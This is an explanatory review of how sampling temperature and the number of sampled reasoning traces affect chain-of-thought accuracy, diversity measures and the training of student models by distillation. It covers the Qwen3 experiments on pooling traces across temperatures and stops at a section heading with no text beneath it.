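# Sampling diversity in chain-of-thought generation: temperature, the number of reasoning paths, and effects on student training

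## How sampling produces different reasoning traces, and what a student learns from them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On questions that need several steps, such as school algebra problems, models tend to answer more accurately when they write out the steps first, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The written steps form a reasoning trace. Because the model normally picks each token with some randomness, asking it the same question fifty times can produce fifty different traces. Some traces end in a wrong answer, and a few of the correct ones may use a different method from the rest.

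Engineers can use this variation by drawing many traces and taking the most common answer, or by training a second model on the traces, usually a smaller and cheaper one. Training a second model this way is called distillation, and it requires choosing in advance the sampling temperature (T), which controls how random each token choice is, and the number of traces to draw per question (N). Researchers disagree about both settings. The small model benefits from varied traces in some experiments, but in others it does better on a few uniform ones, or would have done better still with new questions.

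A trace is a text, and its reasoning path is the way it reaches the answer, so two traces that differ only in wording follow the same path. Diversity is how much the traces for one question differ in the paths they follow. Research teams measure it in different ways.

### From scores to tokens

At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature divides the scores beforehand. For a token i with score z:

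$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1.0 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.6, dividing the scores by 0.6 gives 3.33, 1.67 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03. At T = 0, the whole distribution collapses onto the highest-scoring token (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*). This is greedy decoding, which gives the same trace every time a question is repeated.

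Small differences at one token compound over a trace. Suppose a solution has ten steps with these same scores, and each step succeeds only if the model picks the top token. The chance of getting through all ten is about 13% at T = 0.6 and about 2% at T = 1.0. Real traces are less fragile, because at most positions one token leads by so much that temperature hardly matters, and a model can often correct a slip a few lines later. Temperature matters mainly where two or more tokens have comparable scores. Going from T = 1.0 to T = 0.6 raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1.67, so odds of 10 to 1 become about 46 to 1. If the second token opens a different and equally valid method, the lower temperature suppresses that method just as it suppresses mistakes, because temperature scaling depends only on the scores and not on correctness.

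Most sampling software also removes the least likely tokens. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) observed that tens of thousands of tokens with tiny individual probabilities together create a substantial risk of picking a senseless one. Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With the three tokens above at T = 1.0 and p = 0.9, the top two sum to 0.91, so the third is dropped and the others rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The ten-step solution now succeeds about 4% of the time instead of 2%. Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the model is confident and more when it is uncertain. The older top-k method keeps a fixed number at every step, so it includes bad tokens in the first case and excludes reasonable ones in the second.

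Truncation complicates comparisons between experiments. When the software applies the temperature first, as is common, a cutoff of p = 0.95 keeps two of the three tokens at T = 0.6 and all three at T = 1.0. Two teams that both report T = 1.0 can also be sampling from different distributions if they truncate differently.

### Teacher, student and the correctness filter

In distillation, a teacher model writes reasoning traces and a student model trains on them. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual procedure in two stages. First, the teacher writes a trace and a final answer for every question in a dataset with known answers, and a correctness filter discards each trace whose answer does not match the known one. Second, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the student to assign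 a higher probability to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's text so far.

Distillation can leave a student worse off. Kajitsuka and his co-authors took an earlier comparison of teachers on the MATH collection of competition problems and added each student's score from before distillation. The students had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and in most configurations they scored lower after distillation than before. Distillation mostly helped on fifteen other tasks, which they chose because the teachers led the students by more than 30 points. So when one set of traces produces a better student than another, it may only have done less damage, and the student's starting score is needed to tell.

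The filter checks the final answer but not the reasoning. How much bad reasoning gets through depends on the task, and multiple-choice questions are the worst case because a guess can be correct. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports a manual check of traces from a multiple-choice date-arithmetic task, in which 28% of the traces with a correct answer had incorrect reasoning. Students trained on traces hand-picked for sound reasoning did 5 to 8% better than students trained on the same number of traces that had only passed the filter.

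Right answers rest on invalid reasoning less often when questions have free-form answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of 237 traces contained an error but still reached the right answer, and only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument for it. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models inspected solutions to the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest with integer answers, and flagged 0.99 defects per right-answer trace, of which 0.17 were fatal to the argument, compared with 2.31 fatal defects per wrong-answer trace. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports far higher rates of faulty reasoning behind right answers, from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini, but on 32 questions that the researchers picked because a baseline model had only ever got them right by faulty reasoning. Those figures show that strong models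 can fail in this way, but they can't be used to estimate the rate in an ordinary training set.

Filtering traces for correct answers may matter less than its near-universal use suggests. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter teacher answer 3,000 mathematics questions 16 times each, which gave 22,222 right-answer traces and 25,778 wrong-answer ones. They then trained students on one set or the other. On mathematics benchmarks, students trained on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right-answer traces, and their gain over the starting model was 94.7% as large. They propose that students mainly pick up habits of working, such as splitting a problem and carrying a derivation through, and can learn these nearly as well from a trace with one arithmetic slip as from one without errors.

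This seems to conflict with the 5 to 8% from the hand-picked traces, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. A spurious argument can do more harm to a student learning one narrow multiple-choice task than to a base model learning to reason at length. Yu and his co-authors also found that adding five wrong traces for every right one to a small set of 512 right traces raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The mixture contained six times as much text as the right traces alone, so part of the gain may come simply from having more data.

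### Why one sampled trace can stand in for a distribution

Fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs looks like imitation of examples. It also has a derivation as an approximate matching of probability distributions, which Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out in order to shrink machine-translation networks. Write q(y|x) for the probability that the teacher produces the whole text y in response to question x, and p(y|x) for the student's probability of the same text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student is from the teacher:

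$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y|x)\,[\log q(y|x)-\log p(y|x)]$$

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, lay out the steps from there to ordinary fine-tuning. The part with log q depends only on the teacher. Training the student cannot change it, so it drops out and leaves

$$L=-\sum_y q(y|x)\,\log p(y|x)$$

The sum runs over every text the teacher could write, which is far too many to list. The practical shortcut is to sample one trace ŷ and pretend that the teacher puts all its probability there. Every other term vanishes, and the loss becomes −log p(ŷ|x), which is exactly the SFT loss. With N sampled traces the loss is an average:

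$$L_N=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\hat y_i|x)$$

If the traces come from the teacher's own distribution, at T = 1 and with no filter, this average is an unbiased estimate of L. Its standard error is proportional to 1/√N, so it is a quarter as large with sixteen traces as with one.

Kim and Rush mentioned this sampling estimate but did not pursue it. They trained on a single output per sentence, an approximation to the teacher's most probable translation, and found that it worked well. This is surprising, because that output accounted for an average of only 1.3% of the teacher's probability between German and English and 2.3% from Thai to English. Even the five best outputs together accounted for only 2.8% and 3.8%. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes training on the single most probable output as the limit of distillation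 over whole sentences as the temperature goes to zero.

Sampling whole texts at zero temperature would return the most probable text, whereas greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and can miss that text. Suppose a teacher starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, while after B there is only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.06, although the text starting with B has probability 0.40. Long reasoning traces have many such branching points, so a greedy trace may not be the teacher's most probable solution.

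The derivation also helps in choosing between more traces and more questions. Suppose the loss has variance B between questions, and variance W between traces for the same question. Averaging over Q questions with N traces each gives an error variance of B/Q + W/(QN). For a fixed total of QN traces, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as Q grows. One trace on each of many questions therefore gives a more precise estimate, and repeated sampling is useful when questions with known answers run short. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) reasoned similarly in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that doubling the paths should help less than doubling the data, since new paths bring no new questions.

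Precision in estimating the loss is only a proxy for what the student can do after training. Among these experiments, only the one by Yu and colleagues directly varied the split between questions and traces per question. They held the budget at about 64,000 sampled traces, filtered them for correctness, and went from 500 questions with 128 traces each to 16,000 questions with four each. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks stayed nearly flat for all four students.

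### The other temperature

Temperature has an older meaning in distillation that is easy to confuse with its meaning in sampling. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to reproduce all of a large network's class probabilities instead of only its best guess. The probabilities of wrong answers show which ones are nearly right, but they are often too small to affect training much. The researchers therefore divided the scores used to compute the probabilities by a high temperature in both networks during training, then returned the small network to T = 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a small network trained alone made 146. The small network made 74 after learning from the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

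Sampling temperature and softening temperature use the same softmax formula. Sampling temperature determines which texts the teacher writes, and so which texts are in the training set. Softening temperature leaves the texts unchanged and reshapes the target at each position. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 20 gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. These can serve as targets for a student whose own scores are divided by the same temperature, but a teacher that sampled its words from them would produce gibberish. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) notes that softening never changes the ranking of the teacher's tokens. It moves probability from the top token to the runners-up, and intermediate temperatures worked best on mathematics.

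Softening requires a vocabulary that both models share and the teacher's scores for every token, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold. Training on sampled text needs neither, which is why it dominates chain-of-thought distillation. A separate temperature applies when researchers sample the finished student to test it. Yu et al., for example, used 1.0 for mathematics and 0.6 for science and coding.

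### One question, two temperatures

A hypothetical question shows how temperature and the number of samples affect the training set. At a low temperature, the teacher solves it by a common path 60% of the time and by a rare path 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 30% of the time. The probability that the rare path appears at least once in N samples is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 10% for one sample, 57% for eight and 96% for thirty. If a higher temperature raises the rare path to 15% and errors to 45%, the common path falls to 40%.

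| | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Common path / rare path / wrong | 60% / 10% / 30% | 40% / 15% / 45% |
| Rare path appears at least once, N = 1 | 10% | 15% |
| Rare path appears at least once, N = 8 | 57% | 73% |
| Rare path appears at least once, N = 30 | 96% | 99% |
| Correct traces expected from 8 samples | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Rare path's share of the correct traces | 14% | 27% |

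The higher temperature helps most when the number of samples is moderate. With thirty samples, the rare path is nearly certain to appear even at the lower temperature, so raising it adds little and produces 50% more errors. Even at N = 8, an engineer could draw more samples instead of raising the temperature. Thirteen samples at the lower temperature have about the same chance of including the rare path as eight at the higher one, and they yield about nine correct traces instead of four or five. The case for a higher temperature is stronger when a path is very rare. If the path's probability rises from 1% to 3%, the chance that thirty samples include it rises from 26% to 60%.

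Suppose the traces for this question are identical up to a point and then take one of two paths. The fine-tuning loss at that point is lowest when the student's probabilities for the two paths equal their proportions in the training data. With a single trace, the target is 100% for the path that trace took. With many filtered traces, the target is 86% and 14% at the lower temperature, and 73% and 27% at the higher one. Neither pair matches the teacher's own distribution, because the filter removed the wrong traces and scaled up the proportions of the rest.

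The filter also changes how much of the training set each question takes up. With eight samples per question, a question that the teacher solves 70% of the time contributes 5.6 traces on average, while one that it solves 10% of the time contributes 0.8 and is missing entirely 43% of the time. Unless someone caps the number of traces per question, filtering skews the data towards questions the teacher solves more often. A higher temperature can increase this skew if it lowers accuracy more on hard questions than on easy ones.

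Removing duplicates changes the target again. Yuan and his co-authors kept one trace for each distinct list of equations, which left their smaller models with only about five traces per question out of a hundred samples. In the invented case, this leaves one trace per path, so the target is 50% and 50% at either temperature, and temperature affects only whether the rare path is sampled at all. Deduplication can also give more weight to flawed traces that pass the filter. A trace that reached the right answer by a fluke is likely to contain unusual equations, so it remains as one of five traces where it had been one of fifty.

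Varied data also raise the minimum training loss. At the fork, the lowest loss a student can reach equals the entropy of the target, about 0.41 for the 86/14 split and 0.59 for the 73/27 split. The higher loss on high-temperature data is therefore partly due to this entropy, and is weak evidence that the student is learning less. Yan and his colleagues saw a higher loss on traces sampled at T = 1.0 than at T = 0.6, but the T = 1.0 traces mostly produced better students. An unusually low loss can be a warning sign. *CoT-Factory* (2026), a study of how to write the missing reasoning into records of an AI agent's actions, compared its approach with a rival method that had optimised its text to make the next action predictable. The rival's training loss started at about 0.95, unusually low compared with real reasoning, and the paper links this to a collapse of diversity.

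The same study swept the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.0. Under greedy decoding, only 67.3% of items passed quality control within eight attempts, as expected when all eight attempts are identical. Nearly all items passed at T = 0.3 and above, but raising the temperature beyond 0.3 still added 6.67 points to the student's score on agent tasks. Since the pass rate had levelled off, something besides correctness produced that gain. The paper's explanation is that sampling at higher temperatures covers more valid reasoning paths. This is plausible, but temperature also changes wording, and the student's score alone can't separate the two effects.

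### Scoring a set of samples

Average accuracy is the share of all sampled traces that are correct: C correct traces out of N give C/N. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K sampled traces is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, gave the estimator that most later work uses:

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1-\binom{N-C}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

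The fraction is the probability that K traces picked without replacement from the N are all wrong. Averaging the estimator over questions gives the benchmark score. Putting the average accuracy a into 1 − (1 − a)^K instead gives an estimate that is biased downwards. With four samples, one of them correct, and K = 2, the estimator gives 0.50 and this formula gives 0.44.

Average accuracy and Pass@N can rank temperatures in opposite orders. For example, on a two-question test, a model might solve the first question 90% of the time and never solve the second at one temperature, but solve them 80% and 5% of the time at a higher one. Average accuracy then falls from 45% to 42.5%, while Pass@50 rises from 50% to 96%, because a model that solves a question 5% of the time will usually solve it at least once in fifty attempts. Chen and colleagues found this pattern early on. For one of their smaller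 models, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. When traces are filtered for a training set, Pass@N is the probability that a question keeps at least one trace, and average accuracy is the fraction of the teacher's output that passes the filter.

Unlike Pass@K, self-consistency doesn't assume that somebody can recognise the correct trace. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 traces per question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. The method relies on correct traces reaching the same answer while wrong ones scatter over many. In the invented question, the right answer gets 70% of the vote at the lower temperature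 and 55% at the higher, so it wins comfortably at both. The question that a model solves 5% of the time counts towards Pass@50, but its correct answer will nearly always lose a vote.

### Measuring diversity

None of these scores measures whether two correct traces differ in substance. The direct test that takes the least computation is to compare their equations. Yuan and his co-authors treated two traces as the same path when their lists of equations were identical. They deliberately counted 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different, so that the student would see that the order can vary. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) uses the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and treats 7 × 5 − 10 − 1 and 7 × 5 − (10 + 1) as one solution. Written out step by step, the two give different equation lists, so Yuan's rule would count them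 as two paths.

A second family of measures compares wording. N-gram distance and Self-BLEU score how many short runs of tokens the traces share. Embedding distance turns each trace into a vector meant to capture its meaning and compares the vectors. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such measures on 80 pairs of correct solutions against human judgments of whether each pair used the same approach. The measures missed real differences because correct solutions to the same problem share much of their set-up regardless of method, with a median word overlap of 61%. They also overstated trivial differences. Rewriting such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0 was enough to push same-approach pairs further apart than pairs that differed in approach.

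The team instead had a strong language model sort the correct solutions into clusters by approach. Its clusters matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with one another on 80%. Judged against these clusters, the older measures usually distinguished one approach from several but were much worse at distinguishing two from three. This is a problem for temperature experiments, because raising the teacher's temperature may well add one approach to a set that already has a couple, and will certainly change the wording.

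*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) measures overall diversity as the number of distinct clusters, and useful diversity as the number of clusters among correct responses divided by the number of correct responses. If six correct traces cover two paths, useful diversity is 0.33. If 21 correct traces cover the same two paths, it is 0.10, although the student still has both paths to learn from. The count tends to rise with the number of samples and the ratio tends to fall, so neither can be used to compare sets of different sizes.

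Trace probability takes less computation than any of these, since the teacher produces it while sampling. Yan and colleagues take the geometric mean of a trace's token probabilities, so that long traces don't score low merely for being long, and plot how widely the values spread at each temperature. The spread shows how far sampling has moved from the teacher's most likely text. However, two traces with the same mean probability can follow entirely different paths. Wang and colleagues also found that PaLM's length-adjusted probabilities for different traces to the same question were similar whether the answers were right or wrong.

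The last approach measures the traces' effect on a model instead of their text. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) introduced the G-Vendi score, which uses the gradient of each trace, meaning the direction in which training on it would move a model's weights. The score is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 10 if they spread equally over ten independent directions. Near-random text can also score high. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *In Good GRACEs*, a study of how to predict which teacher will suit which student. An untrained student acting as its own teacher scored higher than all the real teachers, because its near-random output produced gradients in every direction. A student trained on that output reached 4% accuracy. They paired the score with the average size of the gradients, which grows when the text is uninformative or far from what the student would write.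 Both numbers went up when they raised the teacher's sampling temperature.

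## Qwen3 models sampled at thirteen temperatures

Voting over many sampled traces goes back to 2022, when Wang and colleagues published self-consistency. The method helped other models besides PaLM. With sampling at T = 0.5 or 0.7, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 4.1% under greedy decoding to 7.3% for Google's UL2, from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA, and from 60.1% to 78.0% for the stronger of two GPT-3 versions. The first five or ten traces brought most of the gain.

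The gain depended on the traces being different. Beam search, which keeps several of the most likely texts, produces less varied traces than sampling. UL2 answered 25.3% of a set of algebra questions correctly with ten sampled traces, but only 21.2% with ten beam-search traces. With a single trace, beam search did better, scoring 23.6% against 19.7% for sampling. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) describes a newer variant that builds the vote into the sampling, so that the model directly favours answers that many plausible paths support.

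If someone can recognise a correct trace, one in a thousand is enough and no vote is needed, so the choice of temperature has different consequences than it does with voting.

### The experiment and its flat averages

Wu and colleagues sampled four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, at every temperature from 0.0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. They generated one trace per question at temperature 0.0 (greedy decoding) and 1,024 at each of the other twelve temperatures, for a total of 12,289. The questions came from five benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME (30 problems each), the 134 hardest problems in MATH500, 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and 200 Hi-ToM stories with questions about who believes what.

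A question counted as solved if at least one trace was correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. To guard against lucky guesses, the researchers had GPT-5 check the reasoning on every AIME problem that a model got right in 3% of its traces or fewer, and kept only the traces it judged valid.

Average accuracy hardly changed with temperature. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of correct traces was nearly the same at all temperatures on all five benchmarks. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) reported a similar result for nine earlier models, which answered multiple-choice questions ten times each. GPT-3.5's accuracy on 1,000 questions did not differ significantly between T = 0.0 and T = 1.0 (p = 0.403). Above 1.0 its text became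 incoherent, and on a smaller exam its accuracy fell to zero at about T = 1.6. The paper recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it makes results repeatable without lowering accuracy. However, on two of the ten exams, accuracy on individual problems varied significantly between temperatures while the average stayed the same.

A small test of a newer reasoning model also found little effect of temperature. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems in four set-ups, with and without extended reasoning and with and without an instruction to work step by step. Each temperature had 156 answers, one per problem and set-up. Accuracy was 31.4% at T = 0, 32.1% at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1.0. The best and worst temperatures differ by four answers, and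 each percentage has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Regrading the answers by hand changed the scores by 7 to 10 points, far more than temperature did.

Salah and Muneer also report that extended reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6 at T = 0 and by 14.3 at T = 1.0. With reasoning, the model got 42 of 78 answers right at T = 0 and 43 at T = 1.0. The multiplier grew because the number of right answers without reasoning fell from 7 to 3.

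### What pooling the temperatures adds

Wu and colleagues compared the pooled traces from all thirteen temperatures with 1,024 traces at T = 0.6, the usual setting for these models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers of reasoning models mostly suggest values between 0.6 and 1, partly because lower temperatures can trap a model in repetitive loops. The table gives the percentage of questions solved at least once, first at T = 0.6 and then with the pool.

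| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 → 66.7 | 73.3 → 80.0 | 97.0 → 97.8 | 32.6 → 40.0 | 93.0 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 → 73.3 | 66.7 → 76.7 | 95.5 → 98.5 | 36.0 → 40.0 | 83.0 → 92.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 → 50.0 | 43.3 → 50.0 | 92.5 → 95.5 | 29.7 → 35.4 | 37.0 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0 → 36.7 | 23.3 → 30.0 | 88.1 → 94.0 | 25.7 → 31.4 | 71.5 → 82.5 |

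The average gain is 7.3 points. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smallest model's 16.7-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to five problems. The Hi-ToM results are the least trustworthy. The researchers note that weaker models sometimes solve these stories for spurious reasons, and the smallest model beats one nearly three times its size by 34.5 points on this benchmark. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain is 6.6 points.

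Wu and colleagues explain the gain by plotting each question's average accuracy at one temperature against its average accuracy at another. Easy questions have high accuracy at both temperatures, and medium ones have lower accuracy at both. Hard questions are solved only rarely at one temperature and never at the other. Impossible questions are never solved at either. Average accuracy stays flat because it depends mostly on the easy questions, while the number of questions a large pool of traces can solve depends on the hard ones.

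The worked example is problem 24 of AIME 2025, which asks how many times sin(7π sin(5x)) equals zero between 0 and 2π. A solver has to see that sin(5x) must equal k/7 for a whole number k from −7 to 7, and then count the solutions for each k. Qwen3-4B did this in two of 1,024 traces at T = 0.7 and in none of 1,024 at T = 0.9, where typical attempts guessed the count from approximate crossing points.

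### How much of this is chance

A question with two successes in 1,024 samples could easily have none in the next 1,024. If its true success rate at T = 0.9 were also 2 in 1,024, it would have no successes about 13.5% of the time. With that same rate at all twelve temperatures, it would look unsolved at one or more of them 82% of the time, and would then often count as hard in a plot of two temperatures. The description of the failed traces adds little, because if the problem has only one workable method, traces that miss the answer will also miss the method.

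The pool also had twelve times as many traces as the baseline, which would help with rare successes even if temperature had no effect. Wu and colleagues controlled for this in one case, drawing 13,312 traces per question from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 at T = 0.7, slightly more than the whole pool. This larger sample included correct final answers to some new questions, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind them invalid, so it solved no problems that 1,024 traces had not. Pooling temperatures solved two more of the thirty problems, a gain of 6.67 points. The same model's gain from pooling was four problems when compared with T = 0.6, which suggests that T = 0.7 alone solves two that T = 0.6 misses.

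The long run is good evidence against the simplest chance explanation. A question with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024 at T = 0.7 would produce about 26 correct traces in 13,312, and the chance of seeing none is negligible. So the two problems solved only in the pool must have success rates much lower than 2 in 1,024 at T = 0.7.

However, the rate might be equally low at every temperature. The other eleven temperatures supplied 11,264 traces, about 46% of the traces compared. If each of the two problems had only one valid trace, both traces would fall outside T = 0.7 by chance about one time in five. If each had five valid traces, all at other temperatures, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The evidence therefore depends on a handful of traces and on GPT-5's verdict on each of them.

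The control also covers only one model, one benchmark and one temperature. It can't test problem 24, which the model had already solved at T = 0.7; testing that problem would take a long run at T = 0.9. For the other nineteen combinations of model and benchmark, the gain combines the effects of temperature and of drawing twelve times as many samples.

### Entropy and the comparison with reinforcement learning

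Wu and colleagues also asked whether a model's uncertainty indicates which traces are correct. For each token, they computed the entropy of the model's probabilities before temperature scaling, then averaged it over the trace. On easy and medium questions, raising the temperature increased the entropy of incorrect traces much faster than that of correct ones, so correct traces had higher entropy than incorrect ones at low temperatures but lower entropy at high temperatures.

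Some developers filter out high-entropy traces because they treat them as uncertain. On problem 25 of AIME 2025, two of 1,024 traces were correct, and their entropy was not reliably lower than that of the rest. Two traces are too few to describe a distribution, but they show that such a filter can discard a question's only correct traces. Filtering a training set this way risks losing the hard questions first.

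The team then compared pooling with reinforcement learning, meaning further training that rewards a model for correct answers. Polaris-4B-Preview is Qwen3-4B after such training. With long reasoning switched on for both models, the original Qwen3-4B solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems when its traces were pooled over temperatures from 0.0 to 1.4. Polaris solved the same number at T = 1.4. Both failed on problems 14 and 15, and each failed on one that the other solved. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B never matched Polaris, however many of the available traces the researchers counted.

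This result is weaker than it sounds because only Qwen3-4B was sampled at several temperatures, and Polaris might also have solved more that way. Polaris was clearly ahead when each model had few attempts, and most users read only one answer.

### The verifier and the twelvefold cost

All of these gains assume a verifier that can tell correct traces from wrong ones. Suppose a question has two correct traces among 12,289, and a verifier accepts both but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about 123 wrong traces, so a random pick from the accepted traces is correct less than 2% of the time. Dorner et al. (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, proved that the accuracy of two common selection methods depends precisely on the verifier's tradeoff between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. They also showed that results with few samples generally can't predict results with many.

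This condition is easier to meet in distillation when the training questions have known answers, because the correctness filter replaces the verifier. The obstacle is the number of samples. A question with a success rate of 2 in 1,024 has a 12% chance of yielding a correct trace in 64 samples and a 1.6% chance in eight, so the hard questions that drive this experiment's results would seldom enter a training set.

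Sampling at twelve temperatures takes about twelve times as much computation as sampling at one. To reduce this, the team dropped temperatures 0.1 to 0.3, because higher temperatures also solved the questions that those settings could solve. They also stopped sampling a question once at least 80% of the answers at each temperature agreed and the agreed answer was the same at every temperature. These changes saved 27% of the computation for the smallest model and 46% for the 8-billion-parameter model, which still needed more than six times as much as sampling at a single temperature. The share of questions solved barely changed except on Hi-ToM, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model's share fell from 55.0% to 42.0%.

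### One temperature, tuned to the number of samples

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) made the missing equal-budget comparison in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They sampled Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, typically 1,500 times per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They fitted a smooth curve to each question's success rate and computed which split of K attempts across temperatures would solve the most questions. No other mixture of those temperatures can do better on the same questions, so the result is an upper limit on the gain from pooling.

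The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench questions that Qwen3-8B solved at least once. The equal split spreads the attempts over 38 temperatures up to 4.2, many of them useless, so it is a harsher version of the pooling that Wu and colleagues used.

| Attempts per question | T = 0.6 | Best single temperature | Equal split | Best possible mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 53.4 | 58.5 |
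| 16 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 76.4 | 79.9 |
| 128 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 90.5 |
| 512 | 93.0 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 95.7 |

The best mixture is almost no better than the best single temperature, while T = 0.6 falls behind as attempts increase. Part of the gain over T = 0.6 in the Qwen3 experiment may come from T = 0.6 being too low for 1,024 attempts. The pattern holds across models and benchmarks. The best mixture did not beat the best single temperature in any of the twelve combinations at 1, 16, 256 or 1,024 attempts. The test slightly favoured the single temperature, because Orly and his co-authors chose it with hindsight but scored the mixture on held-out questions. A mixture does beat a temperature that stays the same for every number of attempts, by about 10% in some cases.

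The best temperature differs between questions, and the hardest questions are solved over a narrower range, so it is surprising that mixing temperatures helps so little. Orly and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that splitting the attempts between two temperatures gives each question only half of them at its best temperature. Suppose two questions are each solved in 0.2% of attempts at their own best temperature, never at the other's, and in 0.15% of attempts at a temperature in between. If 1,000 attempts are split evenly between the two best temperatures, each question has a 63% chance of being solved. If all 1,000 use the temperature in between, the chance is 78%. Splitting does better only if the success rate in between is less than about half the best rate.

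The other reason is that, for a given number of attempts, temperature matters only for some questions. At any sensible temperature, a model given 1,000 attempts will solve a question it gets right half the time, and will almost never solve one it gets right once in 100,000 tries. Temperature matters for the questions it gets right roughly once in 1,000 tries, and since these are of similar difficulty, they tend to share a workable temperature.

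This also explains why the best temperature often rises with the number of attempts, as Chen and colleagues had seen with Codex. For a single question, the temperature with the highest success rate is best for any number of attempts. Across a set of questions, more attempts make the overall result depend more on the harder ones, which often do better at higher temperatures. Mistral's best temperature on LiveCodeBench was 0.3 for one attempt, 0.8 for 16 and 1.0 for 1,024, while Qwen3-0.6B's stayed at 0.7 throughout. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) derives sufficient conditions for such a rise but doesn't claim a universal law.

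The finding that average accuracy is flat does not hold for every model in the same data. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy was 58.5% at T = 0.1 and 57.1% at T = 1.2. Mistral's fell from 18.6% at T = 0.3 to 11.2% at T = 1.2, while Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 1.1% at T = 0.1 to 5.1% at T = 0.7, then fell to 1.9% at T = 1.2. A strong model tolerates a wide range of temperatures on questions within its ability, but a weak one may not.

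The Hi-ToM results again look unreliable. Qwen3-8B did best on Hi-ToM at T = 2.5 to 3.0, although its single-attempt accuracy on programming problems had dropped to 11.3% at T = 3.0. Each Hi-ToM question has 15 options, the grader took the first option mentioned in the text, and the analysis kept only questions that the models mostly got wrong. Under those conditions, near-random text can score well by chance.

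Orly and colleagues excluded questions whose best success rate was below 1 in 1,000 and stopped at 1,024 attempts. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about pools of 12,000 traces, where success rates near 1 in 10,000 decide the outcome. It also does not include AIME. Their argument about difficulty implies that a single well-chosen temperature should be enough for these larger pools too, but testing this directly would take far more samples per question than either team drew.

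## Fine-tune-CoT: up to 64 teacher traces per question

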